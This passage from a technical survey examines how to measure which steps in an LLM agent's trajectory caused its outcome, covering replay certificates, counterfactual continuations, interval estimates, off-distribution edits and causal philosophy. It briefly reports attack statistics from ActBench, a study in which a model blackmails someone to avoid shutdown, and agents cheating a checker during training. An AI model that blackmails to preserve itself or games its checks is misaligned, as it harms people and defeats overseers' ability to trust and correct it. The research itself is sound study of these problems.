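To see how common restoration is, Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model agents classify 41 papers on agent failures. The first found 22 papers that changed an agent's history or state partway through and continued from there, and the second found 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working state and continued the same agent, and the second found three. Those counts drop to zero and two if Min and colleagues' work is classified as re-execution. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took the papers from their own reading list, and the agents read summaries of them, so the counts are only a rough guide.

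The census did not count how many papers measured the fidelity of their replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp separately examined the methods closest to their proposal, including *Causal Agent Replay* and *Who&When Pro*, and found none that reported a measured rate of agreement suited to its claim. REFLECT, which inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and re-runs the agent, does not state how it restores the earlier state.

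The paper also gives an example of what can go wrong without intervention. In ActBench, a collection of attacks on agents, replies from outside services carried the harmful content in 84.9% of 9,199 successful attacks. They also carried it in 84.6% of the labelled tasks overall, so their high share of the successes is not evidence that they are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio was 1.15 (95% interval 0.63 to 2.02), so the data do not show that service replies were more dangerous than local files.

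Under the proposed standard, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour would:

- restore a working state from the middle of the run and change only the part of the history that the claim names;
- continue the same agent by actually running it;
- publish a replay certificate, which is the measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs when nothing has changed, with the pass mark fixed in advance;
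- show that the check can detect a difference when there is one.

A certificate for a claim about one particular run requires exact agreement between two runs with the same randomness. If the claim is about averages, the certificate requires repeated runs whose results agree within a stated margin. The standard also allows a method that doesn't run an intervention each time, if its users have validated it against interventions on a representative set of cases.

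This proposal comes from a workshop paper, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied it in full. It covers changes to the history, but a test that changes an action needs the same certificate. The certificate would fit under "effective state" on the CA-ID Card.

### A fault that every file check missed

Every replay can match the original run even when the tester is not studying the intended agent. In the first version of the ALFWorld audit, Haiyue Zhang reports no divergence in 20,538 replays with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy. The audit then used a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a defective chat template. A chat template turns a list of messages into the single string that the model reads, with markers showing who wrote each message.

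The copies of the affected file were identical and all contained the fault, so every hash matched. A person eventually noticed an inconsistency in the metadata. Zhang predicted that correcting the template would move the measured rates by 12.0 percentage points, and they moved by 12.3 in a new set of replays. The new replays covered 1,082 of 1,225 usable turns. The missing turns all came from trajectories of at least 44 turns, so the corrected rates are less certain for long tasks.

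A tester can look for this fault by printing the exact input the model receives and comparing it with the format the model's developer specifies. Repeating the runs could not have exposed the fault, because every repetition would have used the same template.

### Checks to run first

Before replaying, the tester should replace tools that have side effects with mocked versions. Otherwise, sixteen continuations of a customer-service task could send sixteen emails or issue sixteen refunds. Recorded replies are rarely enough, because an agent that takes a different action will soon make a call that the original agent never made. A simulated service that keeps its own records can answer new calls, and the tester can restore those records with the rest of the state.

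The next check is to restore a sample of states, continue each one with a fixed script, and compare every tool reply and the final state with those from a separate run of the same script without a restore. Comparing only success or failure would have missed every divergence that Pakhomov and Nijkamp found. The tester should report the match rate and the number of restorations that failed outright.

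The last check uses the model again. The tester runs two identical sets of continuations for each sampled step and reports how often the estimated contributions differ. As Matteson points out, this requires only one extra batch. If the estimates from the two sets differ in sign at 15% of steps, a judge that disagrees with the replay at the same rate has not been shown to be wrong.

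## Running continuations and estimating a step's effect

Once a tester can restore states reliably, estimating a step's contribution means running the agent forward from it many times and averaging the results. In the ALFWorld audit *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang treats each step as follows:

1. Restore the state just before the step.
2. Take the action the agent actually took, let the agent continue to the end, and record 1 for success or 0 for failure. Do this n times, restoring the state and using a new seed each time.
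3. Sample actions from the agent's policy in the same state until there are K different valid alternatives to the actual action.
4. Take each alternative in turn and run it to the end n times in the same way.
5. Subtract the average outcome of the alternatives from the average outcome of the actual action.
6. Attach an interval that shows how far chance could have moved the result.

Zhang first used n = 3 runs per action and K = 4 alternative actions, or 15 continuations per step. If the actual action succeeds in two of its three runs and the alternatives succeed in three of their twelve, the estimated contribution is 0.67 − 0.25 = +0.42. If 300 draws do not produce four alternatives, the step has no estimate and drops out of the test.

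The reference here is the average over the four alternatives, which count equally however rarely the policy would choose them. The actual action is excluded. Both choices make this reference different from a fresh draw from the policy. A tester who wants the fresh-draw reference can replace stages 3 and 4 by drawing a new action from the policy for every continuation. For a fixed number of runs, this also gives more information about the policy's average than running old actions a second time.

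The textbook formula for a confidence interval computes the margin of error from the observed success rates, so if every run fails, the margin is zero and the result looks certain. The bootstrap, which resamples the recorded outcomes, has the same defect, since resampling three failures always gives three failures. *Causal Agent Replay* uses a bootstrap for the difference between two outcomes. For a single success rate, it uses a Wilson interval, which keeps a sensible width even when every run fails. Newcombe's interval does the same for a difference between two rates.

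### Why the original outcome is not enough

The recorded outcome is a single sample, so it can't be used as the actual action's success rate. Using it would also give the actual action at every step in the trajectory the same value, so the ranking of the steps would depend only on the alternatives. In a failed run, each step would score 0 minus the alternatives' success rate. The steps whose alternatives succeed most, often early ones, would get the most blame whether or not the agent made a mistake there.

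Testers also tend to pick runs by their outcome, and a collection of failed runs includes some that failed through bad luck. The size of this bias varies. Zhang re-ran the actual action at four steps in each of 30 failed ALFWorld runs, and 4.1% of the continuations succeeded, compared with 27.7% in Canale and Soulis's back office. Treating the original failure as a success rate of zero would have been nearly right for Zhang's runs and badly wrong for Canale and Soulis's, and a tester can't tell which case applies without re-running the steps.

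### What a few runs can show

Suppose the actual action fails in all three of its runs. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.632. Three failures therefore exclude only success rates above 0.632 at one-sided 95% confidence. An action with a 60% success rate would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time.

By the same reasoning, twelve failures among the alternatives rule out an average success rate above 0.221. So if all fifteen continuations fail, the measured contribution is zero, but the true contribution could be anywhere from about −0.22 to +0.63.

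More runs help, at a price.

| Runs per action | Highest success rate not excluded if all runs fail | Median width of the interval for a contribution | Continuations per step | GPU-hours for 1,768 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.632 | 1.66 | 15 | 27 |
| 8 | 0.312 | 0.97–1.01 | 40 | 72 |
| 16 | 0.171 | 0.59–0.61 | 80 | 145 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.10 (calculated, if all runs fail) | 500 | 905 |

The interval widths for 3, 8 and 16 runs come from Zhang's measurements on 172 ALFWorld steps. A step's contribution must lie between −1 and 1, and the interval from three runs covers 83% of that range. The GPU-hours are extrapolated from Zhang's averages of about 3.7 seconds and 3,000 generated tokens per continuation, using a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 processor. A larger model or a longer task would require far more GPU-hours.

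Where outcomes vary, precision improves more slowly, because halving the interval takes four times as many runs. In the locked room, taking the key contributes 0.4 compared with a fresh draw. The margin on that estimate is roughly ±0.72 with three runs per branch, ±0.31 with 16 and ±0.12 with 100. A tester needs about 20 runs per branch for an 80% chance of showing that the key had any effect. For the same chance of showing that it mattered more than the door, which contributes 0.2, the tester needs about 110, because the difference is half as large and both estimates are noisy. Testing whether a judge ranks steps correctly can therefore take several times as many runs as testing whether one step had an effect.

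How the tester divides the runs also affects the standard error. With 16 runs for each of five actions, the actual action gets 16 runs and the alternatives share 64, so most of the noise comes from the actual action's runs. If the actual action and the alternatives have similar success rates, giving 40 runs to the actual action and 40 to the alternatives combined reduces the standard error by a fifth without adding runs.

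### How many steps are pivotal

The first version of Zhang's audit covered 50 trajectories by Qwen2.5-7B. It tested 2,034 steps, of which 1,768 had four alternatives. Of those 1,768 steps, 540 (30.5%) had a non-zero measured contribution. The paper concluded that most steps in a trajectory make no difference to the outcome.

The revised version drops that interpretation of the figure because the arithmetic of fifteen outcomes explains nearly all of it. The actual action has a fifth of the runs, so its measured contribution is exactly zero only when it also has a fifth of the successes, which requires the total number of successes to be a multiple of five. For example, a single success gives +0.33 if it follows the actual action and −0.08 if it follows an alternative, so the step counts as pivotal in both cases.

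| Outcomes of the fifteen continuations | Steps | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1,204 | Always zero |
| Mixed, number of successes not a multiple of five | 509 | Never zero |
| Mixed, five or ten successes | 55 | Zero or not, depending on which actions succeeded |

The 30.5% is therefore close to the share of steps whose fifteen continuations did not all end the same way (31.9%). If the outcomes at each step had been randomly assigned to the five actions, about 537 steps would have counted as pivotal, and the observed 540 differs from that by no more than chance would explain (p = 0.39). If the agent succeeds 10% of the time whatever it does at a step, that step is idle, but this procedure would label it pivotal about 79% of the time.

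Every continuation failed at 1,184 of the 1,228 steps with a measured contribution of zero. Much of the apparent sparsity may therefore come from an agent that was going to fail anyway, which reveals little about which decisions matter to an agent that can do the task. Testing on tasks that the agent sometimes solves would be more informative.

Llama-3.1-8B had a higher share of pivotal steps (38.3% of 792), but its outcomes also varied more often when Zhang re-ran the same action, so the comparison doesn't show that more of its decisions mattered.

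Counting only the steps whose interval excludes zero avoids the arithmetical problem but leaves very few steps. Newcombe's interval excluded zero at 24 of Qwen's 1,768 steps, or 1.4%, which is less than the 5% of steps at which 95% intervals can exclude zero by mistake. The true share of pivotal steps in these trajectories remains unknown.

### Measuring the same steps twice

The revised audit used about as many continuations as the first (27,520 against 27,318) on a tenth as many steps. Zhang selected four steps, spread from early to late, from each of 43 trajectories. At each of these 172 steps, the actual action and the four alternatives from the first study each got 16 continuations in bank A and 16 more in bank B with different seeds. The two banks share their starting states and actions, so any disagreement between them is measurement noise.

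The table compares estimates from bank A, using some or all of its runs, with the full estimates from bank B.

| Runs per action in bank A | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation, all steps pooled | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 | 0.092 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 | 0.056 |

Pearson correlation compares the values themselves, and a few large ones can dominate it. The correlation of 0.736 means that steps with large effects in one bank tended to have large effects in the other, so replay at this depth is a reasonable guide to which steps have large effects and roughly how large they are. The small average difference is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because most of the estimates were close to zero in both banks.

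Spearman correlation compares only the order of the steps, and 0.330 is poor agreement for two measurements of the same thing. Zhang had set 0.5 in advance as the minimum for calling the order stable. The 95% interval, 0.13 to 0.52, just includes that threshold, so the failure to reach it isn't conclusive. Going from 3 to 16 runs hardly improved the order, probably because most steps' estimated effects are so close to zero that one extra success can move a step past many others. The original three-run estimates from the first version did even worse. Their Spearman correlation with bank B at the same steps was only 0.063, which makes them a very weak measure for ranking steps across trajectories.

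Credit methods mostly have to rank steps within one trajectory, and the banks agreed better on that ranking. The median Spearman correlation was 0.600 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.80), but this covers only 29 of the 43 trajectories. The other 14 had no order to compare because all four steps had the same value in at least one bank. Of the 258 pairs of steps within trajectories, 108 were tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150 pairs (69%), compared with 50% expected from guessing.

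Only 3 of the 172 effects were individually distinguishable from zero in bank B, and only 1 in bank A. Zhang's interval is cautious because it allows for error in all five actions at once, so more effects might be distinguishable with a less strict interval. Even so, 16 runs per action is too few to support claims about most single steps, such as "the judge credited step 12, which did nothing". Of the 105 steps whose estimated effect was exactly zero with three runs, 31 had a non-zero estimate with 16, but none of those 31 was distinguishable from zero.

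These results limit the score a judge can be expected to reach, because even perfectly faithful credit can't match a noisy measurement perfectly. If the noise in the two banks is independent and equally large, perfect credit would have a Pearson correlation of about √0.736 = 0.86 with either bank. There is no equally simple formula for rank correlations, and Zhang withdrew an attempt to correct the first study's rank correlations for noise after the correction failed validation. It is safer to report the judge's agreement with the first bank alongside the second bank's agreement with it.

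The agreement between Zhang's two banks probably overstates repeatability, because both used the same alternatives. Sampling new ones would add another source of disagreement. The study also covers only one model in one environment, and each of its 43 trajectories had to have enough steps with four alternatives.

### When later steps get redrawn too

Redrawing an early step also redraws the pivotal decisions after it. *Causal Agent Replay* compares its redraws with the observed run, so an idle early step can look like the cause. To avoid this, its point-of-commitment rule places the cause at the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Redrawing only the decisions after that step no longer rescues the run.

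For example, in a locked-room attempt that failed because the agent left the key behind at step 2, redrawing step 1 or 2 gives a 0.4 chance of success. Redrawing step 3 or 4 gives none, because the key is already out of reach. The rule correctly identifies step 2 as the latest step with an effect. When Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step process with a pivotal middle step, it identified that step, and redrawing the step after it had no significant effect.

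The rule selects the last step with a detectable effect, however small, so it can pick the wrong step when a late one offers a slim chance of recovery. Suppose there is a spare key under the doormat, and an agent that reaches the door without a key finds it one time in ten. Redrawing step 2 now succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% of the time, and redrawing step 4 succeeds 10% of the time. Leaving the key behind is still the mistake that reduced the chance of success most. With 16 continuations, a bootstrap interval for step 4 will include zero about 93% of the time, so the rule will usually not select that step. With 100 continuations, the interval will exclude zero about 99% of the time, and the rule will select the agent's failure to look under the mat. Collecting more data therefore makes the rule more likely to miss the main error.

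The rule can also give the wrong answer because of bad luck. If the agent does everything right but the lock happens to jam, redrawing the last step will usually succeed, so that step counts as the cause under the rule. Re-running the original action would usually succeed too, which would show that there was nothing wrong with it.

Re-running the actual action removes the bias that made idle early steps look important, but later decisions still vary in both branches, so the estimates are noisy. With 16 runs per branch, the estimate for the idle step 1 of the locked room has a margin of about ±0.34. The noise is greatest where the outcome is still uncertain, so a list of the steps with the largest measured effects will tend to include some idle steps from those parts of the run. Using the same randomness in both branches could reduce the noise, but Shah does not do this because it is hard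 once the branches contain different text.

### How concentrated the critical steps are

Another way to limit the noise is to remove the randomness from the agent's later actions. *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples new actions at one state and then has the agent always choose the most likely token. It defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward across the sampled actions.

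In the locked room, an agent that always makes its most likely choice opens the door whenever it has the key. Criticality is then √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 at the key, √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4 at the door, and zero at the two idle steps. When nothing else in the run is random, criticality is the typical size of a contribution at that state, measured against a fresh draw. It has no sign, and it describes the decision the agent faced rather than the action it took.

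Shen and colleagues measured the criticality of 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks, in which an agent searches for documents and reads them. Over half of the states had a criticality near zero, and about 10% were above 0.4. For a task that can only succeed or fail, a value above 0.4 means that between 20% and 80% of the sampled actions lead to success, so the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. States before searching or opening a web page were more critical than those before reading or answering, and the first few states were generally more critical than later ones. But neither the type of action nor its position was enough to identify the critical states.

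This is better evidence of concentration than the 30.5% from ALFWorld, because it measures how much the reward moves and not only whether an estimate differs from zero. However, the measurement uses an agent that always picks the most likely token, which is not quite the agent that produced the trajectory. If the most likely later choices always repair an early mistake, the early state will have a criticality of zero, even though the original agent sometimes fails to recover. The near-zero values also depend on how many actions the tester samples at each state, as the ALFWorld zeros do.

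Measuring criticality at every state takes a lot of computation, so Shen and colleagues use the entropy of the agent's choice as a substitute. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions. High-criticality states had higher entropy on average (p = 0.002). Ignoring ties, the effect size corresponds to the more critical of two states having the higher entropy about 71% of the time. A tester who can run only a limited number of continuations could use entropy to decide where to run most of them. But Shen and colleagues acknowledge that entropy misses states where the agent is confidently wrong, so the tester should also replay a random sample of the low-entropy steps. Otherwise the test would leave out some of the agent's most serious mistakes, and the tester could not estimate how common pivotal steps are.

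## Keeping the altered trajectory realistic

Even a perfectly restored replay can give a misleading result if the tester's change leaves the agent with a history it would never have produced. Suppose a coding agent opens a settings file at step 4 and sees that the server's time limit is 5 seconds. At step 6 it writes that the limit in the settings file is too short for the test. At step 9 it raises the limit, and the test passes. To find out whether opening the file mattered, a tester deletes step 4 from the history, keeps steps 5 to 8 and has the agent continue from step 9.

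The agent now reads its own message about a file it apparently never opened. It may trust the message and raise the limit anyway, which makes step 4 look as if it had no effect. It may open the file again and run out of turns. Or it may decide the message is a mistake and drop a correct plan, which makes step 4 look essential. The outcome depends on how the agent handles an inconsistent record, so it is a poor measure of what opening the file contributed.

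The off-distribution problem is that a language model's behaviour is hard to predict on text unlike anything it normally reads or writes, so a changed outcome may reflect the model's confusion and not the loss of the step. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time after an idle step, 80% after a realistic alternative and 60% after a deletion that confuses it. The idle step contributes nothing, but measuring by deletion gives it a contribution of 0.2, the same as unlocking the door in the locked room.

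Executed replay from step 4 avoids the dangling reference because the agent rewrites every step after the replacement, including the old step 6. But the replacement itself can still be unrealistic. An incoherent replacement, such as closing a file that isn't open, makes the result hard to interpret. A replacement can also be coherent but improbable for this agent, such as editing a file without reading it. The replay then measures a real effect, but of a choice the agent rarely makes.

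### The same problem in image and text classifiers

Researchers had already met this problem when testing explanations of image classifiers. An explanation method ranks an image's pixels by importance, and the obvious way to test the ranking is to blank out the top-ranked pixels and measure how far the classifier's accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) objected in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier trained on intact images has never seen blanked ones, so its accuracy may fall for that reason alone. Their remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) also blanks the pixels in the training images, trains a new classifier on them and measures its accuracy.

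On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, blanking 90% of the pixels at random left the original classifier with almost no accuracy, but a retrained classifier still got about 63% of the images right, compared with about 77% when nothing was blanked. Most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information. Several popular explanation methods did no better than a random ranking under the new test.

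But retraining leaves the tester studying a different classifier, which may rely on pixels that the original ignored. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal argued that a classifier's output on a text with missing words depends partly on accidents of its training, such as its random starting weights, so an explanation built on that output does too. They proposed training the classifier on partly masked texts from the start, so that such texts are familiar when it is tested.

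The warning applies to agents too, but the remedy mostly doesn't, because training an agent on histories with missing steps would change its policy, and contribution depends on the policy. However, the tester can get a realistic alternative action by sampling again from the agent's policy, whereas an image classifier doesn't produce images, so the tester has to guess what a realistic altered image looks like. Deletion curves, which remove many steps at once, lose this advantage.

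### Letting the agent supply the alternative

An action sampled from the policy at the restored state is realistic by construction, at least for that agent. The main drawback is the need to sample repeatedly, because many draws will repeat the original action, some of them in different words. For example, a coding agent might open a file with one command and, on the next draw, print it with another, which is the same decision. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) deals with this by comparing actions by meaning instead of by tokens. The user has to choose which features of meaning matter, which can be tricky in some settings according to the paper, but it also offers a way to find them without supervision.

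The clearest comparison between sampled and hand-written alternatives comes from work on written reasoning, where the unit is a sentence and there are no tools. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues cut off a model's solution to a mathematics problem just before a chosen sentence and have the model continue from there 100 times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original and compare their final answers with those reached after the original sentence. Sentences that set out a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, influenced the answer more than sentences of calculation.

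Keeping only the resampled sentences whose meaning differs from the original means the original is compared with those sentences instead of with all the resampled ones. This avoids the near-zero scores that unfiltered resampling gives to sentences the model nearly always writes. But if 97 of the 100 new sentences repeat the original meaning, the estimate is based on only three continuations.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compares inserting a hand-written sentence into a model's reasoning with resampling until the model produces a sentence expressing the same idea. In decision-making tasks, inserted text had small and unstable effects compared with resampled text. A tester who relied on insertions could therefore conclude that an idea hardly matters when the model had merely failed to take up a sentence it did not write.

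After the tester replaces a sentence, the model also often writes something equivalent a few lines later, so the replacement appears to have had little effect. Macar and colleagues therefore resample each time the content reappears, until it stays out. Planning statements were hard to remove this way, but removing them had large effects. By contrast, in a scenario where a model may blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did.

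The same thing could easily happen with agents. Suppose the coding agent succeeds 80% of the time if it reads the settings file at some point and 20% if it never does. Suppose also that when the tester replaces the step that opens the file, the agent opens it later in nine runs out of ten. The success rate after replacement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so opening the file at step 4 raises the success rate by only 0.06, although reading it at all raises it by 0.6.

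Both numbers are right, and they answer different questions. Contribution, as defined for a single step, includes the agent's ability to make up for a change, so 0.06 is the correct credit for opening the file at that moment. A tester who wants the value of the information has to keep the agent from the file for the rest of the run, and this is where realism starts to suffer again. If the agent has an even chance of opening the file at each of the next five steps, only about 3% of its natural runs avoid it at all five. Each resampled action is one the agent might take, but the run as a whole is one it would rarely produce. (Steps that back each other up cause a related difficulty even without any repetition.)

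It is unclear how far these findings extend to tool actions. Even in the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues changed sentences of reasoning, not actions in a working environment. A model can easily contradict an earlier sentence, but an agent may be unable to undo sending an email or deleting a file. Removed searches and file reads probably reappear often because the agent can repeat them, while irreversible actions probably reappear less often.

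### Writing a replacement

When testers need an alternative that the policy won't supply, or want to change one particular piece of information, they can write a replacement step that is neutral or has a different meaning.

Neutral replacement works well when a small change removes only the information in question. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives an example from research on the internal workings of language models. A model has to complete a sentence about a conflict that began in 1889 and ended in "18", followed by two missing digits. Changing 1889 to 1801 keeps the sentence natural, but the start date now rules out almost no end years. The paper cautions that many other uses of language allow no such simple substitution. For instance, swapping two sentences changes the words at many positions at once.

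A step in an agent's trajectory rarely has an obvious neutral replacement. A tester might replace a search result with "no results found", but that message implies the information doesn't exist, which may leave the agent worse off than knowing nothing. A harmless action such as looking around is closer to neutral, but it still uses a turn, and an agent near its turn limit may fail because it lost that turn.

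A replacement with a different meaning is easier to interpret, provided that the agent accepts it. In *Project Ariadne*, a small single-author preprint, Khanzadeh (2026) had a model replace the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning with a contradiction of that step, then let the agent continue. The final answer stayed nearly the same for 96% of science questions and 92% of general-knowledge questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. Khanzadeh concludes that much of the agent's reasoning about facts does not determine its answers.

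That conclusion is too strong, because Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer. This shows that the agent could recover from a false sentence, perhaps by reasoning, but not whether it needed the true one. The percentages are also weakly supported, since the paper describes a set of 500 questions but reports its overall rate of 77% for only 30 audited traces.

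An unrealistic edit can therefore make a step's measured effect too large or too small. It can confuse the agent, which makes a step that had no effect look pivotal. The agent can also notice that something is wrong and ignore the edit, which makes a pivotal step look as if it had no effect. A tester can't correct for this by assuming that every measured effect is too large.

### Filtering out bad replacements

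A validity filter checks each proposed replacement before the expensive continuations begin. Meng (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents*, a single-author preprint, describes a training method built around one. For a selected step, the method makes four kinds of change:

- deletion, which removes the step;
- neutral paraphrase, which restates the step in other words;
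- evidence substitution, which exchanges the evidence that the step relies on;
- tool-output perturbation, which alters a tool's reply.

A frozen copy of the agent then runs four continuations for each kind of change. The step's contribution under that intervention is the difference in verified success between the original and changed versions. Meng stresses that the four differences measure different things, but the training credit is their weighted sum, with weights of 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The total alone doesn't show whether a step scored well because deleting it reduced success or because altered evidence misled the agent.

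Each replacement must meet four conditions before the trajectory continues. It must be well formed, and any tool call must fit the tool's required format. Its support score, based on word overlap, must be at least 0.35, and its score from a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another must be at least 0.55. If a replacement fails, the method tries again at most twice.

The table shows the results in percent. "Long texts" means answering questions about long documents, and ScienceWorld is a text-based environment for simple experiments.

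| | Long texts | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Web and tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements rejected | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| Off-distribution, with the gate | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| Off-distribution, without the gate | 12.8 | 15.4 | 13.7 | 17.1 |

The gate cut the off-distribution rate by more than half in every group. But the paper doesn't explain how it identifies off-distribution replacements, and the rows are hard to reconcile because rejecting 2.6% of replacements can't by itself lower the rate by 7.7 points. The figures would fit if the first row counts only replacements that still failed after the retries.

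The remaining 5 to 7% could matter a lot in a test of step credit. In ALFWorld, 1.4% of Qwen's steps had intervals that excluded zero. If pivotal steps are about that rare, a few per cent of confused continuations could produce as many spurious effects as there are real ones.

The gate modestly improved training. Without it, average task success fell from 78.9% to 77.4%, and the rate at which agents cheated the checker rose from 3.9% to 5.2%. The full method's success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across training runs, so the fall in success is at most weak evidence that the gate helps.

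Training on the paraphrase alone gave 75.3% success, close to the 75.0% for deletion, 75.6% for evidence substitution and 74.7% for altered tool replies. A paraphrase that kept the meaning should show a contribution close to zero, so credit based on it should be mostly noise. Either the paraphrases changed the meaning, or much of the benefit came from something other than measuring what steps contributed.

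Paraphrase is more useful as a control. If rewording a step without changing its meaning lowers the success rate by 0.1, the agent is sensitive to the edit itself, so a drop of 0.1 after a real substitution is weak evidence that the step's meaning mattered. The same process should write both the paraphrase and the substitution, so that they are about equally unfamiliar to the agent.

A strict similarity filter would remove the alternatives that differ most from the original action, which may be the ones with the largest effects. Shared wording is also a poor guide to whether a change matters. "Take the red key" and "take the blue key" share three words in four, but the choice between them may determine whether the task succeeds. "Examine the desk" and "look around" share no words, and possibly neither affects the outcome. *DynaCF* (2026), a method for reward models (models that score answers),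 requires an altered answer to share at least 55% of its tokens with the original by default, and more for mathematics and code. That suits its purpose of testing whether the score depends on surface features such as length while the content stays the same, but a test of step credit needs the decision to change.

### Steps with no realistic alternative

Some steps have hardly any realistic alternatives. In the first version of the ALFWorld audit, Zhang could not draw the required four alternatives from the policy at 266 of 2,034 steps for Qwen2.5-7B (13.1%) and 290 of 1,082 steps for Llama-3.1-8B (26.8%), so the audit did not measure what those steps contributed.

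Among Qwen's steps, the only ones Zhang checked for this, the excluded steps were the low-entropy ones, where the policy was most confident, so they are not a random sample. This follows from the procedure. If the policy puts 99% of its probability on one action, 300 draws will produce a different action only three times on average. The chance of getting at least four such draws is about 35%, and they would also have to be valid and different from each other.

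A step that an agent takes confidently may be trivial or crucial. An agent at a locked door with the key has one sensible option, which is to unlock the door, and the rest of the task depends on it. Another agent may confidently search the wrong drawer every time. If a judge correctly blames that search, the audit can't confirm the judgment, because the agent never takes a different step to compare it with.

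The excluded steps add to the uncertainty. Taking the audit's non-zero measurements at face value, 30.5% of Qwen's measurable steps counted as pivotal. Over all its steps, the share could range from 26.5%, if none of the excluded steps would have counted, to 39.6%, if all of them would. For Llama, the share is 38.3% of measurable steps and between 28.0% and 54.8% of all steps. These ranges overlap, so the exclusions alone could explain the difference between the models, even before allowing for noise.

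Zhang points out that running more continuations doesn't help, because they only improve the estimates for steps that already have alternatives. The same selection carried over to the later two-bank study, which lost three of the original 50 trajectories entirely because each had fewer than four usable steps.

Filling the gaps with zeros would be worse, because a test of step credit would then count the agent's most confident decisions as having no effect. *DynaCF* uses a zero when no altered answer passes its checks, and gives the training example its full weight, but there a zero only means that the method gave no reason to distrust the example.

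A tester could accept fewer than four alternatives, but then the reference would differ from step to step. A fresh draw always gives an estimate, but the estimate is close to zero for steps where the agent is confident, for the reason Mahale gives. The tester could also force an action from ALFWorld's list of permitted commands. The history would stay coherent, and the replay would show how much depended on the agent's choice, but it would test an action the agent almost never takes. Estimates from forced actions belong in a separate column from the policy-drawn ones, next to the number of steps that had too few alternatives and how confident the agent was at each.

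## Steps that back each other up or act only together

Testing one step at a time can give a misleading result, even if the tester restores the state perfectly, draws realistic alternatives and runs thousands of continuations. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a file it hasn't located. It can search by file name or search the text of every file for the error message, and either search finds the file. The agent fixes the bug 90% of the time if it knows where the file is, and 10% of the time if it doesn't.

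In one run, the agent does both searches out of habit. Replacing either one alone leaves the success rate at 90%, so each has a contribution of zero, but replacing both lowers the rate to 10%. Philosophers call this kind of redundancy overdetermination.

In another run, the agent searches by name, finds the file and skips the text search it would otherwise have done. This is preemption, where one cause produces the result and so prevents a backup from producing it. If the tester replaces the name search, the agent does the text search and still succeeds 90% of the time, so the name search's contribution is again zero. Removing recorded steps in pairs won't reveal why, because the text search isn't in the record.

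Joint causes lead to the opposite error. Suppose an agent changes a database without saving a copy, and later deletes the wrong table. The data is lost only because both steps went wrong, so correcting either one would have saved it. Each step therefore looks fully responsible, and the two effects add up to more than the total loss.

The zeros for the searches correctly measure their contribution. But most people who read the log of the preemptive run would say the agent fixed the bug because the name search found the file. If a judge gives that search high credit, a single-step test will count the credit as unfaithful.

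### Lewis's account and the cases against it

Philosophers have argued about cases like these since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes David Lewis's 1973 theory, in which one event depends causally on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes it as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. Lewis later adapted his theory to events that involve chance, so that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would have been much less likely without it. This is close to what a step's contribution measures.

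Lewis knew that something can be a cause without passing this test. Suppose two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, who would have fired if A hadn't, holds back. The death doesn't depend on A, but A plainly caused it. Lewis handled such cases by looking for a chain of dependence. The bullet in flight depends on A's taking aim, and the death depends on the bullet in flight, because by then B has given up. A is therefore a cause, and B is not, because no such chain leads from B to the death.

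This answer often fails for agents, because their backups stay available. After skipping the text search, the coding agent can still run it later. If the agent lost the file's location a step later, it would search again and probably succeed, so the fix doesn't depend on that link in the chain. The chain holds only if the agent can no longer search, for instance because it has run out of turns.

Ned Hall's example of two children raises the same problem for Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. Billy's rock is on its way until the bottle breaks, so no link in the chain from Suzy's throw to the shattering makes a difference to whether the bottle breaks.

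In 2000 Lewis proposed that a cause is something that influences whether, when or how the effect happens. A lighter rock from Suzy would have broken the bottle differently, while a lighter rock from Billy would have changed nothing. Critics object that this definition counts too many things as causes. In Jonathan Bennett's example, rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February, but it would go against common sense to say that the rain caused the fire. The problem would be worse for agents, since almost any step changes the wording of later messages or when the tests pass.

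### Holding other facts fixed

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for test but let the tester apply it while holding some other facts fixed. They describe a situation by variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version, in which X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

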